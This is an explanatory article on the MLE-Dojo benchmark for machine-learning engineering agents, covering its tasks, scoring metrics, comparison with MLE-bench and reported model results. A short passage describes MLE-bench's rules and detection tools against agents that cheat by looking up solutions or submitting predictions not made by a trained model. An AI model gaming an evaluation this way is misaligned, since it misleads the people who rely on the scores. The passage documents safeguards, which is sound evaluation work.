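# MLE-Dojo: an interactive environment for training and testing machine-learning engineering agents

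## What is MLE-Dojo, and how does an agent work in it?

MLE-Dojo is an open-source software environment for training and testing language models on machine-learning engineering, the work of building a predictive model from a dataset to meet a given goal. This involves preparing data, choosing and training models, debugging code and tuning settings, usually over many rounds. MLE-Dojo's tasks come from about 200 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a given dataset. A language model reads a competition's description, writes Python code, receives the results of running it, and revises the code. The environment ranks the model's predictions against those of the people who entered the original competition.

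Eleven researchers built MLE-Dojo, nine at the Georgia Institute of Technology and two at Stanford. Rushi Qiang and Yuchen Zhuang are listed first on the paper, and the other authors include Bo Dai of Georgia Tech and Percy Liang of Stanford. The paper was released in May 2025 and appeared later that year in the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

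Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built MLE-Dojo to address a shortage of practice tasks for agents. They compared six earlier benchmarks for machine-learning engineering and counted no training tasks in any of them. The two largest, OpenAI's MLE-bench and a data-science benchmark called DSBench, had 75 and 74 tasks, all for evaluation. MLGym, the only one of the six that they classed as an interactive environment, had 13. Agents in MLE-bench also interact with their environment, running and revising code for hours, but MLE-Dojo adds a standard channel that returns a score after every submission. The researchers wrote that machine-learning tasks are scarce because each needs a dataset that somebody has cleaned, split and paired with a way of grading, whereas ordinary programming tasks can be collected in bulk from GitHub, where developers post bugs and their fixes.

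### Kaggle, agents and environments

The host of a Kaggle competition publishes training examples with their correct answers and a held-out test set, whose answers competitors cannot see. Competitors fit a model to the training data, run it on the test data and upload a file of predictions. Kaggle scores the file with a metric fixed in advance and places the competitor on a leaderboard. The top finishers earn bronze, silver or gold medals. The held-out test set keeps competitors from winning by memorising the training examples.

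Most Kaggle competitions have two leaderboards. Kaggle computes a live public score on one portion of the test set and keeps another portion for a private ranking, which it reveals only at the end. It does this because people submit many times, and someone who keeps every change that raises the public score will end up with a model fitted to the quirks of the public portion. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) charts competitions in which the public and private scores diverged in this way, and treats the private score as the truer measure.

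In this field, an agent is a language model that acts in steps, choosing an action and seeing the result before choosing the next. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a program around it, called a scaffold, to prompt it, carry out its actions and manage its memory. MLE-Dojo comes with a simple scaffold named MLE Agent, which was used for the published results. AIDE, a more elaborate scaffold, has also been connected to MLE-Dojo. It searches a tree of candidate solutions, drafting new ones and fixing or improving old ones. The same language model can do better or worse under a different scaffold, so a score reflects both the model and the scaffold.

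The MLE-Dojo paper calls its environment "Gym-style" after OpenAI Gym, a software library that gave researchers a common way to connect a learning program to a simulated world. Gym was built for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. The library's central function is `step`. In Gymnasium, a later library of the same design, `step` is the only way to move the simulation forward (*Gymnasium*, 2024). The program passes an action to `step`, and the original Gym returns values that include an observation, a numerical reward and a flag that marks the end of the episode (*Behavior Cloning in OpenAI using Case Based Reasoning*, 2020). MLE-Dojo keeps this design, but the agent submits Python scripts instead of joystick moves. The agent takes every action through one call, `env.step(action_type, action_args)`, and a researcher can swap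 in another model or scaffold without changing the tasks.

### The tasks

Qiang and colleagues reviewed about 600 Kaggle competitions by hand, looking for clear descriptions, available data and suitable metrics, and dropping datasets that were too large to handle. They took 68 tasks from MLE-bench, leaving out seven that were unavailable, too big or tied to particular software packages. They took another 74 from DSBench, and scraped and prepared 75 more from Kaggle. The total was 217, but some competitions appeared in more than one source, so the first release has about 200 without the duplicates.

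MLE-Dojo says its tasks were chosen to be neither for beginners nor too difficult, but about thirty of the competitions on its list are tagged "Beginner", including Titanic, an exercise in predicting which passengers survived. None of those thirty is in the evaluation set, so they make the training material easier without inflating test scores. The datasets range from a 26-kilobyte table to 206 gigabytes of chest X-rays.

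The team set aside 150 tasks for training and 50 for evaluation, favouring for evaluation the competitions that earlier benchmarks had already used. The 50 fall into four groups: 10 on tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet), 9 on language, 10 on images, and 21 in a mixed group named MLE-Lite. This last group comes from the low-complexity part of MLE-bench. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, put a competition there if they judged that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting the time the models take to train. (The MLE-Dojo paper gives the size of MLE-Lite as 22 competitions, but its list has 21.)

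The training and evaluation tasks may overlap. In one of the 50 evaluation tasks, `lmsys-chatbot-arena`, the agent must predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Another competition in the full list, `llm-classification-finetuning`, is not among the 50 but has the same tags, the same metric and the same size to the hundredth of a megabyte, so the two appear to use the same data. This would affect only one evaluation task, but it would be safer to remove `llm-classification-finetuning` before training an agent on the full training set.

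Every task is packaged in a standard format that follows the one Chan and colleagues designed for MLE-bench. The package contains a description taken from the competition's web pages, the dataset, code that checks and grades a submission, and a snapshot of the human leaderboard. A public folder holds what the agent may read, such as the description and a sample submission that shows the required format, while a private folder holds the answers. Alongside these folders, `prepare.py` arranges the data and `metric.py` computes the score. MLE-Dojo does not redistribute the datasets, so users download them from Kaggle through its official interface and have to check each dataset's licence themselves.

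Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition has ended, so nobody outside Kaggle can grade predictions on the original test set. Most tasks in MLE-Dojo therefore use the original training data, which comes with answers, split into a new training set and a new test set.

Splitting the original training data leaves the agent with fewer examples to learn from than the human competitors had, and the leaderboard compares it with people whose predictions Kaggle graded on different examples. Chan and colleagues faced the same problem. They usually made the new test set a tenth of the original training data, and checked that the sample submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets. On that basis they expected agents' scores to be comparable with human ones, "especially on average". That seems right to me for averages, but less so for any single competition,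 where a tiny difference in score can move an agent a few places on the leaderboard. Qiang and colleagues warn that the splits may have biased their ranking of tasks by difficulty.

### What the agent sees and does

Each task runs in its own Docker container, an isolated package of software that behaves the same way on any machine. Inside the container, a sandbox executes the agent's code under time and memory limits that the researcher sets. The agent cannot access the private folder.

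After each action, the agent receives a text observation. Depending on the action, this may be information about the task, the printed output of its code, an error message, or a score. Errors include code crashes and faults in the submission file, such as mismatched columns. Submissions are scored on the competition's own metric and on HumanRank, which is roughly the share of human competitors that the submission beats and also serves as the reward. The agent can also look back at its earlier steps. MLE-Dojo keeps a log of every action and reply, separate from the model's side of the conversation, and researchers can use these records, called trajectories, as training material.

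Qiang and colleagues describe the exchange as a partially observable Markov decision process, meaning that the agent sees only part of the state of its world. The test answers are hidden, and the agent's information about the training data is limited to what it has printed. In a plain Markov decision process, an agent sees the complete state and can choose its next action from that alone, roughly as a chess player can. In MLE-Dojo, a single observation, such as an error message, is of little use without the code that caused the error and the attempts that came before. In the formal model, the agent therefore chooses each action based on the history of the exchange, which is also why the scaffold's handling of memory matters.

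The environment defines five basic actions, and researchers can register more:

- `request_info` returns facts about the task, such as the description, the sample submission, or the location of the data.
- `validate_code` runs a piece of code and returns its output or its error. It needs no submission file and gives no score, so it suits debugging and looking through the data.
- `execute_code` runs a complete script, checks the submission file that the script wrote, and grades it. Each call counts as a full competition entry, and no other action produces a score.
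- `get_history` retrieves past steps.
- `reset` restarts the environment from scratch.

MLE-Dojo computes the feedback from `execute_code` using the same hidden answers that decide the agent's result, whereas a Kaggle competitor sees only the public score until the end. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes repeated score reports on a fixed test set as a slow leak that lets a developer overfit to unreleased answers. A dozen submissions probably reveal very little, but overfitting would be a real concern with hundreds.

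In the published experiments, MLE Agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model at the start, offered "exactly three actions" from the list: `request_info`, `validate_code` and `execute_code`. The lack of `get_history` matters little, because MLE Agent already gives the model a window of recent steps. Without `reset`, the model continues from its current state.

The same prompt describes the model as a top-ranked Kaggle competitor, sets the goal of reaching the best leaderboard position, and states that guesses made without machine learning will not count. Every script must be self-contained, so the model cannot use a variable from an earlier step. It must reply in JSON, a strict text format that programs can read. If the reply is malformed, the scaffold sends it back with a request to fix the format without changing the content. Otherwise, the model receives the result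 of its action and the number of actions and seconds remaining.

### An episode, step by step

In the 20-newsgroups ciphertext challenge, one of the evaluation tasks, the agent gets encrypted messages from 20 online discussion groups and has to work out which group each message came from. It doesn't need to break the cipher to do this. The sequence of steps below is an illustration, not a record of a real run, but the column names and final model come from code in Qiang and colleagues' paper.

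The agent first uses `request_info` to get the overview, which describes the goal and the metric. Further requests give it the location of the data and the sample submission, which has one column for the message's identifier and one for the predicted group.

Next, the agent uses `validate_code` to run a few lines that load the training file and print the first messages. It has guessed that the column with the messages is named `text`. The script crashes with a `KeyError` because no such column exists, and the environment returns the error and the remaining budget. The agent changes the script to print the column names first, runs it again, and finds that the column is named `ciphertext`. Now it can see the messages, which look like gibberish.

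The agent then writes a full script and calls `execute_code`. The script counts short runs of characters in each message and trains a logistic regression, a simple and fast model that learns how strongly each run is associated with each group. This can work on encrypted text if a phrase common in one group still produces similar runs of characters after encryption. *Encrypted Text Classifier*, a small hobby project on the same challenge, reports over 63% accuracy with this approach, compared with 5% for random guessing among 20 equal-sized groups.

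The submission is valid, and the agent sees its score and its standing against the human competitors. From here on, the agent tunes the model. It might let the model use more character runs or fit the training data more closely, then submit again and keep the change if the score goes up.

Gemini-2.5-Pro, an early 2025 Google model since overtaken by newer ones, did much the same in the real experiment. Its script uses runs of two to six characters, keeps 2,000 of them, and includes a comment that it had raised two settings "again for the final attempt". On the same task, DeepSeek-r1, a Chinese model of the same generation, wrote an eight-layer transformer, the type of neural network that underlies language models. It was to be trained from scratch on a graphics processor and read the ciphertext one character at a time. The environment accepts either approach because it grades only the file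 of predictions. The paper includes both scripts to show how varied the solutions were, but does not give their scores.

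## How is an agent scored, and how does this differ from MLE-bench?

MLE-Dojo's main score, HumanRank, places a submission on the leaderboard of the original competition. If the submission would stand at position p among N entries, its position score is

s = 1 − p/N

Qiang and colleagues calculate s separately for the public and private leaderboards and average the two values. If a submission would rank 150th of 1,000 on one leaderboard and 250th of 1,000 on the other, its position scores are 0.85 and 0.75, and its HumanRank score is 0.80. The same predictions can rank differently on the two leaderboards because the human entrants scored differently on Kaggle's two portions of the test set.

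Competitions' own metrics would make a poor common reward because the same score can mean different things. A score of 1 is perfect if the metric is accuracy, but may be excellent if it is the average error in a taxi fare. HumanRank always lies between 0 and 1, so researchers can average it over any mix of tasks. Qiang and colleagues also say that a better raw score always brings a higher HumanRank, which is true except when the improvement overtakes no human.

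### Ranks and medals

OpenAI's MLE-bench uses medals instead. Kaggle sets its medal thresholds by the number of teams in a competition, and Chan and colleagues apply the same thresholds to every task in MLE-bench, including competitions that never gave medals:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 |
| 250–999 | Top 100 | Top 50 | Top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |
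| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |

In a competition with 1,000 teams, only the top 100 earn a bronze medal or better. An agent could climb from 900th place to 150th on both leaderboards and still have no medal, while its HumanRank score would rise from 0.10 to 0.85. Qiang and colleagues call medals too coarse for this reason, and chose a reward that gives credit for partial progress.

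The difference matters most in reinforcement learning. In one common method, a model makes several attempts at the same task, and training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. If the reward is a medal and no attempt earns one, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. The HumanRank scores of those attempts can still differ, say from 0.2 to 0.6, so training can favour the better ones.

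Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, chose MLE-Dojo over MLE-bench partly for these reasons. The small models they trained won medals in only one or two competitions, always the same ones, so the medal count stayed flat even when the models improved elsewhere. They also note that published medal counts skew towards gold, because a few tasks allow near-perfect predictions and yield golds while most yield no medals. MLE-bench's first results fit this pattern. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model tested in 2024 but since surpassed, won gold in 9.4% of attempts, silver in 4.1% and bronze in 3.4%.

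Medals show when an agent has done very well in a single competition, which an average rank can hide. An agent that finishes near the top of one competition and near the bottom of another can have the same average as an agent that finishes in the middle of both, but only the first has produced a solution that would impress a Kaggle expert. Each place gained on the leaderboard also adds the same amount to HumanRank. In a field of 1,000, moving from 500th to 400th adds 0.10, while moving from 100th to 10th adds only 0.09, even though the second improvement turns a bronze into a gold and is surely much harder.

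Medals also depend on the number of teams. A score of 0.80 corresponds to 30th place among 150 teams, which earns silver, or 200th place among 1,000 teams, which earns no medal. Kaggle varies the thresholds so that a given medal reflects a similar achievement in small and large competitions.

The graded reward seems clearly better for training. For evaluation, it makes sense to report both measures, since they measure different things. MLE-bench already partly does this by also reporting how often an agent beats the median human. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses medal rates on the low-complexity part of MLE-bench and HumanRank on MLE-Dojo.

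### Comparing models with each other

HumanRank compares models with people. Qiang and colleagues add two measures, Elo and AUP, that compare the tested models with each other without using the human leaderboard.

Elo is a rating system best known from chess. Each task counts as a match between every pair of models, and the model with the better raw score wins. Qiang and colleagues then fit the ratings that best explain all the wins and losses together, on a scale centred near 1,000. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the ratings imply that A beats B with probability

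1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

On MLE-Lite, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro had the highest rating, 1257, and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini had the lowest, 753. The 504-point gap implies that Gemini-2.5-Pro would beat gpt-4o-mini about 95% of the time, or on roughly 20 of the 21 tasks. Newer models have far surpassed both.

Elo scores don't reflect the size of a win, so they can disagree with HumanRank. On the nine language tasks, gpt-4o had a slightly higher average HumanRank than DeepSeek-r1, 30.0% against 28.5%, but its Elo score was 200 points lower. A gap that large implies that DeepSeek-r1 would win about three tasks in four against gpt-4o. gpt-4o probably won rarely but by wide margins. With only nine tasks, a couple of different outcomes could also change the ratings a lot.

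AUP, the area under the performance profile, does take account of margins. Qiang and colleagues adapted it from MLGym, the small interactive benchmark mentioned earlier. For each task, they divide a model's error by the lowest error that any of the models achieved. A ratio of 1 means that the model was the best, and a ratio of 2 means that it made twice the error. For metrics such as accuracy, where higher is better, they turn the fraction over. A model with no valid result gets a penalty ratio based on the worst valid one. The performance profile ρ(τ) is then the share of tasks on which the base-10 logarithm of the ratio is at most τ, and the score is the area under that curve:

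AUP = ∫ ρ(τ) dτ, from τ = 1 to τ_max

Here τ_max is the point at which every model's curve has reached 1. If a model is close to the best on most tasks, its curve rises early and the area under it is larger.

The formula above follows the May 2025 preprint, but its lower limit of 1 looks like a misprint. Qiang and colleagues cap the ratios at 100, which has a base-10 logarithm of 2, so the integral runs from 1 to at most 2. The curve never rises above 1, so the integral cannot exceed 1, but the preprint reports values as high as 1.919. If the integral started at 0, it could reach 2, which is consistent with all the published numbers.

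With a lower limit of 0, AUP equals τ_max minus the model's average log ratio. If τ_max was 2 on MLE-Lite, Gemini-2.5-Pro's error was typically about 1.2 times the best (AUP 1.919), and gpt-4o-mini's was typically about 3.2 times the best (AUP 1.492).

AUP scores from different groups of tasks are not comparable, because τ_max depends on the worst ratio in the group. For example, Gemini-2.5-Pro had the highest AUP on both MLE-Lite (1.919) and the tabular tasks (0.798). AUP also depends on the metric used for each task. If one model is right 99% of the time and another 98%, the ratio of their accuracies is 1.01, while the ratio of their error rates is 2. Qiang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in raw scales may bias AUP. Of the three scores, HumanRank is the easiest to interpret and the only one that gives a sense of absolute skill.

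### How MLE-bench works

Chan and colleagues released MLE-bench in October 2024. They started from 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions, dropped those run by Kaggle's users because Kaggle vets them less strictly, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept 75 for evaluation: 22 of low complexity, 38 of medium and 15 of high. Another seven are development tasks, which researchers can use to adjust an agent without using the evaluation set.

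In MLE-bench, an agent has up to 24 hours per competition on a machine with one mid-range graphics processor, so a single pass through the 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 hours of graphics-processor time. The main score is the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have earned at least a bronze on the private leaderboard. Chan and colleagues did not use the public leaderboard because Kaggle entrants sometimes overfit to it. They intended the medal rate to be demanding, and found that only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different competitions.

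The highest medal rate in the first experiments was 16.9%, by o1-preview with the AIDE scaffold. *Pro$^2$ Agent* (2026) has since reported 76.0% with 48 hours per task. The early experiments also show how much the scaffold matters. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, which was built for Kaggle competitions, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds.

Chan and colleagues also wrote rules against cheating. The predictions must come from a trained model, not from the agent's own knowledge, and the agent may not look up solutions online. One tool searches the agent's logs for violations, and another compares the agent's code with the competition's top 50 public notebooks.

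### Is MLE-bench "static"?

Agents in MLE-bench also revise their code for hours. AIDE, for example, keeps prompting the model for improvements until the 24 hours run out or it has produced 500 candidate solutions. Qiang and colleagues contrast MLE-Dojo with earlier benchmarks that they say rely mainly on static datasets or single attempts, which is misleading as a description of MLE-bench. Their own comparison table lists MLE-bench as having an executable environment, though not an interactive one.

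The two benchmarks differ in more specific ways:

| | MLE-bench | MLE-Dojo |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 75 for evaluation, 7 for development | 50 for evaluation, 150 for training |
| Limits in the first published runs | 24 hours | 12 hours and 15 actions |
| Feedback on a submission | Whether the file is valid | Validity, raw score and HumanRank |
| Main measure | Medal rate on the private leaderboard | HumanRank on both leaderboards |
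| Repeated runs | Average, usually of three | Better of two |
| Interface | Any agent that produces a CSV file | Actions sent through `env.step` |

The most important difference during an attempt is feedback. In MLE-Dojo, an agent can submit two versions of its solution and see which scores higher. MLE-bench has a validation server that an agent can consult as often as it likes, but the server only checks the format of the file. To find out whether a change has helped, the agent has to set aside some of its training data, predict the answers and score itself, which it can get wrong. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per task, the number of medals sometimes fell as the hours passed, because AIDE had picked the wrong solution as its best.

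Chan and colleagues designed MLE-bench to work without assumptions about the agent, so a developer can test almost any system on it without rebuilding that system. With MLE-Dojo, the developer must connect the agent to a fixed set of actions. Every agent then produces the same kind of record, with a reward for each submission, which training requires. A researcher could build a similar loop around MLE-bench's grading code, but would still lack a separate set of training tasks.

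The two benchmarks also share 68 competitions, which MLE-Dojo took from MLE-bench. MLE-Dojo's evaluation set has only 50 tasks, so at least 18 of the shared competitions must be in its training set. A model trained on all 150 training tasks and then tested on MLE-bench will be tested partly on tasks it has practised. *AceGRPO* (2026), which describes a method for training agents with reinforcement learning, avoids this by removing all 68 shared tasks from MLE-Dojo, which leaves 134 for training.

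### Tuning to the test set

MLE-Dojo's feedback makes it useful for training, but weakens it as a test because the feedback comes from the same hidden answers that decide the result. Qiang and colleagues let agents submit as often as the budget of 15 actions allowed, and their preprint describes no separate final test.

Kaggle competitors also get scores as they work, so in this respect MLE-Dojo is closer to a real competition than MLE-bench is. But Kaggle has safeguards besides the private leaderboard. As Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks* explains, Kaggle limits daily submissions and counts only two selected solutions towards the final ranking.

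Suppose an agent submits 15 equally good models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 1,000 examples. If the models make unrelated mistakes, chance alone would spread their measured accuracies by a little over one percentage point, and the best of the 15 would look about two points better than it is. Models built by one agent for one task usually share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller. But on a leaderboard where hundreds of people have almost the same score, even half a point may move an agent up many places.

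Experiments on MLE-bench suggest that the advantage of seeing test scores can be substantial over long runs. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites work by Toledo and colleagues in which choosing the final submission by its test score, instead of the agent's own validation score, raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. This gain came only from choosing among finished solutions, and an agent that sees test scores throughout a run can also use them to decide what to try next. The number doesn't carry over directly to MLE-Dojo, where the published runs were much shorter and the measure is different, but it is a good reason not to compare scores obtained with test feedback to scores obtained without it. The official MLE-bench leaderboard makes this distinction, and *Pro$^2$ Agent* follows it by leaving entries that used test-set feedback out of its comparison.

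Keeping the better of two runs adds to the problem, because it means using the hidden answers to choose between them. On MLE-bench, o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% to 34.1% when a medal in any of eight attempts at a competition counted.

This matters little on the 150 training tasks, where the score is used to train the model and doesn't need to be an unbiased measurement. For the 50 evaluation tasks, a fairly simple remedy is to split the hidden answers in two, show the agent its score on one half, and report only its score on the other. Until someone does this, HumanRank scores seem best read as what an agent can reach when it can see its test-set scores.

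### New test sets and old leaderboards

Most tasks use a newly split test set instead of Kaggle's, which creates a separate problem for the comparison with humans. If the new set is slightly easier, the agent will rank higher against them than it should.

Two of the evaluation tasks show how misleading this comparison can be. On `tabular-playground-series-dec-2021`, the average HumanRank of the eight tested models was 1.000000, so all of them, including the weak gpt-4o-mini, outranked every human. (Under the printed formula even first place scores slightly less than 1, so the software probably counts the humans ahead of a submission.) It's very unlikely that all eight models found something every human competitor had missed. Chan and colleagues list this competition among the known issues of MLE-bench because the top score on its leaderboard is very close to the median. A slightly easier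 test set could therefore put an ordinary submission ahead of everyone.

On `santander-customer-transaction-prediction`, the eight models' average score was 0.000000. Human leaderboards usually include some careless entries and unchanged sample files, so it would also be strange for all eight models to rank below every human entry. Perhaps none of the models produced a valid submission, or there is a problem with the new split or the grading code.

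The perfect score on one of these two tasks adds almost five percentage points to every model's average on the 21 MLE-Lite tasks. Because of the zero on the other, a model that beat every human on the remaining nine tabular tasks would still average only 90%.

The age of the competitions favours the agents. Chan and colleagues note that agents can often use techniques that did not exist when the humans competed. A HumanRank score of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that an agent would beat 60% of entrants if the competition were held today.

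Comparisons between models are safer because all the models are scored on the same new test set. If one model has a much higher HumanRank than another across many tasks, a faulty split is unlikely to be the reason.

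## How well have language models done, and has training helped?

For their May 2025 paper, Qiang and colleagues tested eight language models on the 50 evaluation tasks. Three came from OpenAI (gpt-4o-mini, gpt-4o and o3-mini), three from Google (Gemini-2.0-Flash, Gemini-2.0-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Pro) and two from DeepSeek (v3 and r1). Each model worked inside the MLE Agent scaffold, with 15 actions, 12 hours and 32 GB of graphics memory per task. It could read up to 50,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time and write up to 8,192 per reply. Each score is the better of two runs.

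The table shows average HumanRank scores, in percent, for four of the eight models tested. Newer models have since far surpassed all eight.

| Model | MLE-Lite (21 tasks) | Tabular (10) | Language (9) | Vision (10) | All 50 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 61.95 | 42.64 | 38.45 | 42.83 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 58.43 | 38.13 | 28.48 | 34.26 | 44.1 |
| o3-mini | 56.48 | 32.65 | 37.46 | 35.02 | 44.0 |
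| gpt-4o-mini | 21.21 | 15.37 | 13.14 | 10.17 | 16.4 |

The last column is calculated from the paper's table, weighting each group by its number of tasks. By this measure, Gemini-2.5-Pro beat about half of the human entrants, and gpt-4o-mini beat about a sixth. The top three were all reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

These averages combine very different results on individual tasks. On average, the eight models beat 99.5% of the human entrants in a competition to detect insults in online comments, but fewer than 0.1% in one to predict taxi fares in New York.

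Qiang and colleagues concluded that vision tasks were the hardest. The eight models averaged about 26% on them, compared with 29% on language, 32% on tabular data and 44% on MLE-Lite. But Gemini-2.5-Pro did slightly better on vision than on language or tabular data, so the low average comes mostly from the weaker models. The eight models also averaged over 60% on image tasks in MLE-Lite such as telling dogs from cats and spotting cancer in tissue samples. The vision group was probably hard more because of the particular competitions in it, such as translating pictures of molecules into chemical notation, than because they involved images.

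### How the models worked

The models used their 15 actions very differently. When o3-mini ran code, it submitted the result for a score over 90% of the time. gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini did so only about 20% of the time and otherwise used `validate_code`, which gives no score. At 20%, a model gets at most about three scores per attempt, which leaves it little to learn from.

Submitting often wasn't enough to do well. Gemini-2.0-Flash submitted about as readily as the stronger models and had the second-lowest failure rate, but it averaged only 29% over the 50 tasks. DeepSeek-r1's code failed often, both in checks and in submissions, yet it came second overall. A crash uses up an action and some time, but a model can still do well after several crashes if one of its scripts turns out well.

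The stronger models wrote longer programs, which crashed more often but usually produced a valid submission when they did run. Programs from gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini crashed less often when submitted, but often produced no submission file or one in the wrong format. Checking the code first with `validate_code` didn't prevent this because it doesn't check the submission file.

Qiang and colleagues also tracked scores from step to step. DeepSeek-r1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro kept improving into the later steps, while o3-mini usually stopped improving within the first five. The models without extended reasoning sometimes led early on but improved little afterwards.

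From these results, the researchers concluded that the models could improve their work through repeated attempts, but had serious trouble producing long solutions and fixing complex errors. The evidence for these two weaknesses is fairly indirect. The paper reports the number of failures but not how many tries a model needed to fix a given bug, so DeepSeek-r1's failures could be many different bugs that it fixed quickly or a few that it never fixed. As for long solutions, the models had only 15 actions, which makes for a short project, and 8,192 tokens per reply, which restricts the length of any script. A model that did poorly under those limits might have done better with higher ones.

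### Results from newer models

MLE-Dojo has a public leaderboard that its developers say they maintain continuously. A copy from August 2026 contains only one row, a DeepSeek entry with an Elo score of 1214. Elo scores are calculated by comparing models with each other, so the copy must be incomplete and doesn't show which model leads.

No one appears to have published an MLE-Dojo score for any of the leading models released in 2026. The best published score since the original experiment seems to be 54.09%, by Anthropic's Claude-4.5-Sonnet, a September 2025 model that newer ones have also surpassed. It comes from *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, an April 2026 study by researchers at Meta. They used a different set of 62 tasks, so the score doesn't show that Claude-4.5-Sonnet was better than Gemini-2.5-Pro.

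The low-complexity part of MLE-bench, often called MLE-bench Lite, allows a closer comparison because it has only one more task than MLE-Dojo's MLE-Lite group. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), by researchers at Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, tested many 2026 models on it and reported the share of humans that each one beat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.9%, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 85.7%. The highest such score so far is 90.3%, in the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several Chinese universities.

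Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 61.95% on nearly the same tasks in 2025. The newer models had different scaffolds and weren't limited to 15 actions, so better models don't account for the whole gap. But the 2025 agents could see their test scores as they worked, while the leading systems in the Frontis-MA1 comparison had to choose a final solution using their own validation data. The improvement is clearly large, though nobody has measured it on MLE-Dojo itself.

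### Training on small synthetic tasks

The Meta researchers mainly wanted to train agents, and they used MLE-Dojo only to test the trained agents. Reinforcement learning takes thousands of attempts, and attempts at machine-learning engineering are slow because the agent's code usually has to train a model. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* reports that each run of the code took an average of 196 seconds on 60 real tasks from MLE-bench. The researchers blame the size of the datasets, which averaged about four million examples.

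The SandMLE method replaces real tasks with small artificial ones. Language models take the structure of a real competition, move it to a new subject, invent a hidden rule that links the data to the answers, and write a program that generates 50 to 200 examples following the rule. For example, a competition about identifying animals in photographs became one about classifying road damage in 147 blurred images. Code for the artificial tasks ran in 14 seconds on average.

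The difference determines whether this kind of training is practical. The researchers trained each model for 100 updates, with 16 tasks per update and four attempts at each task, for a total of 6,400 attempts. If every attempt ran code 20 times, the maximum allowed, the code would take about 290 days of machine time on real tasks and 21 days on synthetic ones. Splitting the work across many machines would shorten both times but leave the ratio the same.

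The researchers trained models from Qwen3, an open family made by Alibaba, on 848 synthetic tasks. They then tested two of them, with about 14 and 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on the 62 tasks from MLE-Dojo. They also tested versions made by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The examples were records of Claude-4.5-Sonnet working on the 60 real tasks. The table gives HumanRank scores in percent:

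| Model | Scaffold | Untrained | Fine-tuned on examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | MLE Agent | 29.12 | 7.34 | 38.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | MLE Agent | 9.62 | 0.65 | 12.55 |
| Qwen3-30B | AIDE | 25.99 | 28.14 | 28.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIDE | 37.73 | 27.51 | 37.86 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score in all four rows, but only the first gain is large, and the last is too small to be meaningful. Much of the improvement came from submitting valid files more often. With MLE Agent, Qwen3-30B made a valid submission on 71% of tasks before training and 84% after. If tasks without a valid submission count as zero, its average score on the other tasks rose from about 41% to 46%, so a little over half of its total gain came from making valid submissions more often. Under the same assumption, Qwen3-14B's average fell from about 35% to 31%, so its whole gain came from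 making valid submissions on more tasks.

The choice of scaffold mattered more than training for Qwen3-14B. Without any training, it scored almost four times as high with AIDE as with MLE Agent. AIDE had up to 24 hours per task, while MLE Agent had 12 hours and 15 actions. The Meta researchers may also have used the version of AIDE that Qiang and colleagues adapted for MLE-Dojo, which chooses between candidate solutions by their true test scores instead of its own validation scores. If so, the hidden answers helped AIDE pick its best solution.

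The fine-tuned models mostly failed to make valid submissions with MLE Agent. Qwen3-14B made one on only 3.2% of the tasks, or two out of 62, and Qwen3-30B on 17.7%. The Meta researchers say these models were brittle outside the scaffold that had produced their training examples. The reply format is a likely cause. MLE Agent accepts only JSON, whereas the scaffold used in the Meta team's training wraps each action in tags. A model that has learned one format by imitation may keep using it. This would also explain why the same models did much better with AIDE.

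### Borrowing MLE-Dojo's tasks and format

The May 2025 preprint reports no training run, so it offers no evidence that training in MLE-Dojo improves a model. Other groups' projects, including AceGRPO, have since trained models on MLE-Dojo's tasks, often in their own software.

In June 2026, a team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released Agents-A1, a general-purpose agent with 35 billion parameters. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes how they made it. Stronger models attempted machine-learning tasks from MLE-Dojo and from other finished Kaggle competitions. The team replayed these attempts through a grader, kept those that ended in valid and competitive submissions, and cut out stretches where the work got worse. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train Agents-A1 on the remaining attempts, along with examples of web search, science, ordinary programming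 and following instructions, about 100,000 trajectories in all. Because the machine-learning tasks were only part of this training data, the agent's overall performance is very weak evidence of MLE-Dojo's value.

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) report more useful numbers in *MLExpert* because they trained a model specifically for machine-learning engineering and tested it after each stage. They started with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that won medals in 37.9% of its attempts on MLE-bench Lite. Fine-tuning on general coding and tool use raised this to 47.0%, and fine-tuning on machine-learning and scientific work raised it to 62.1%. Reinforcement learning then brought it to 72.7%, level with several much larger models.

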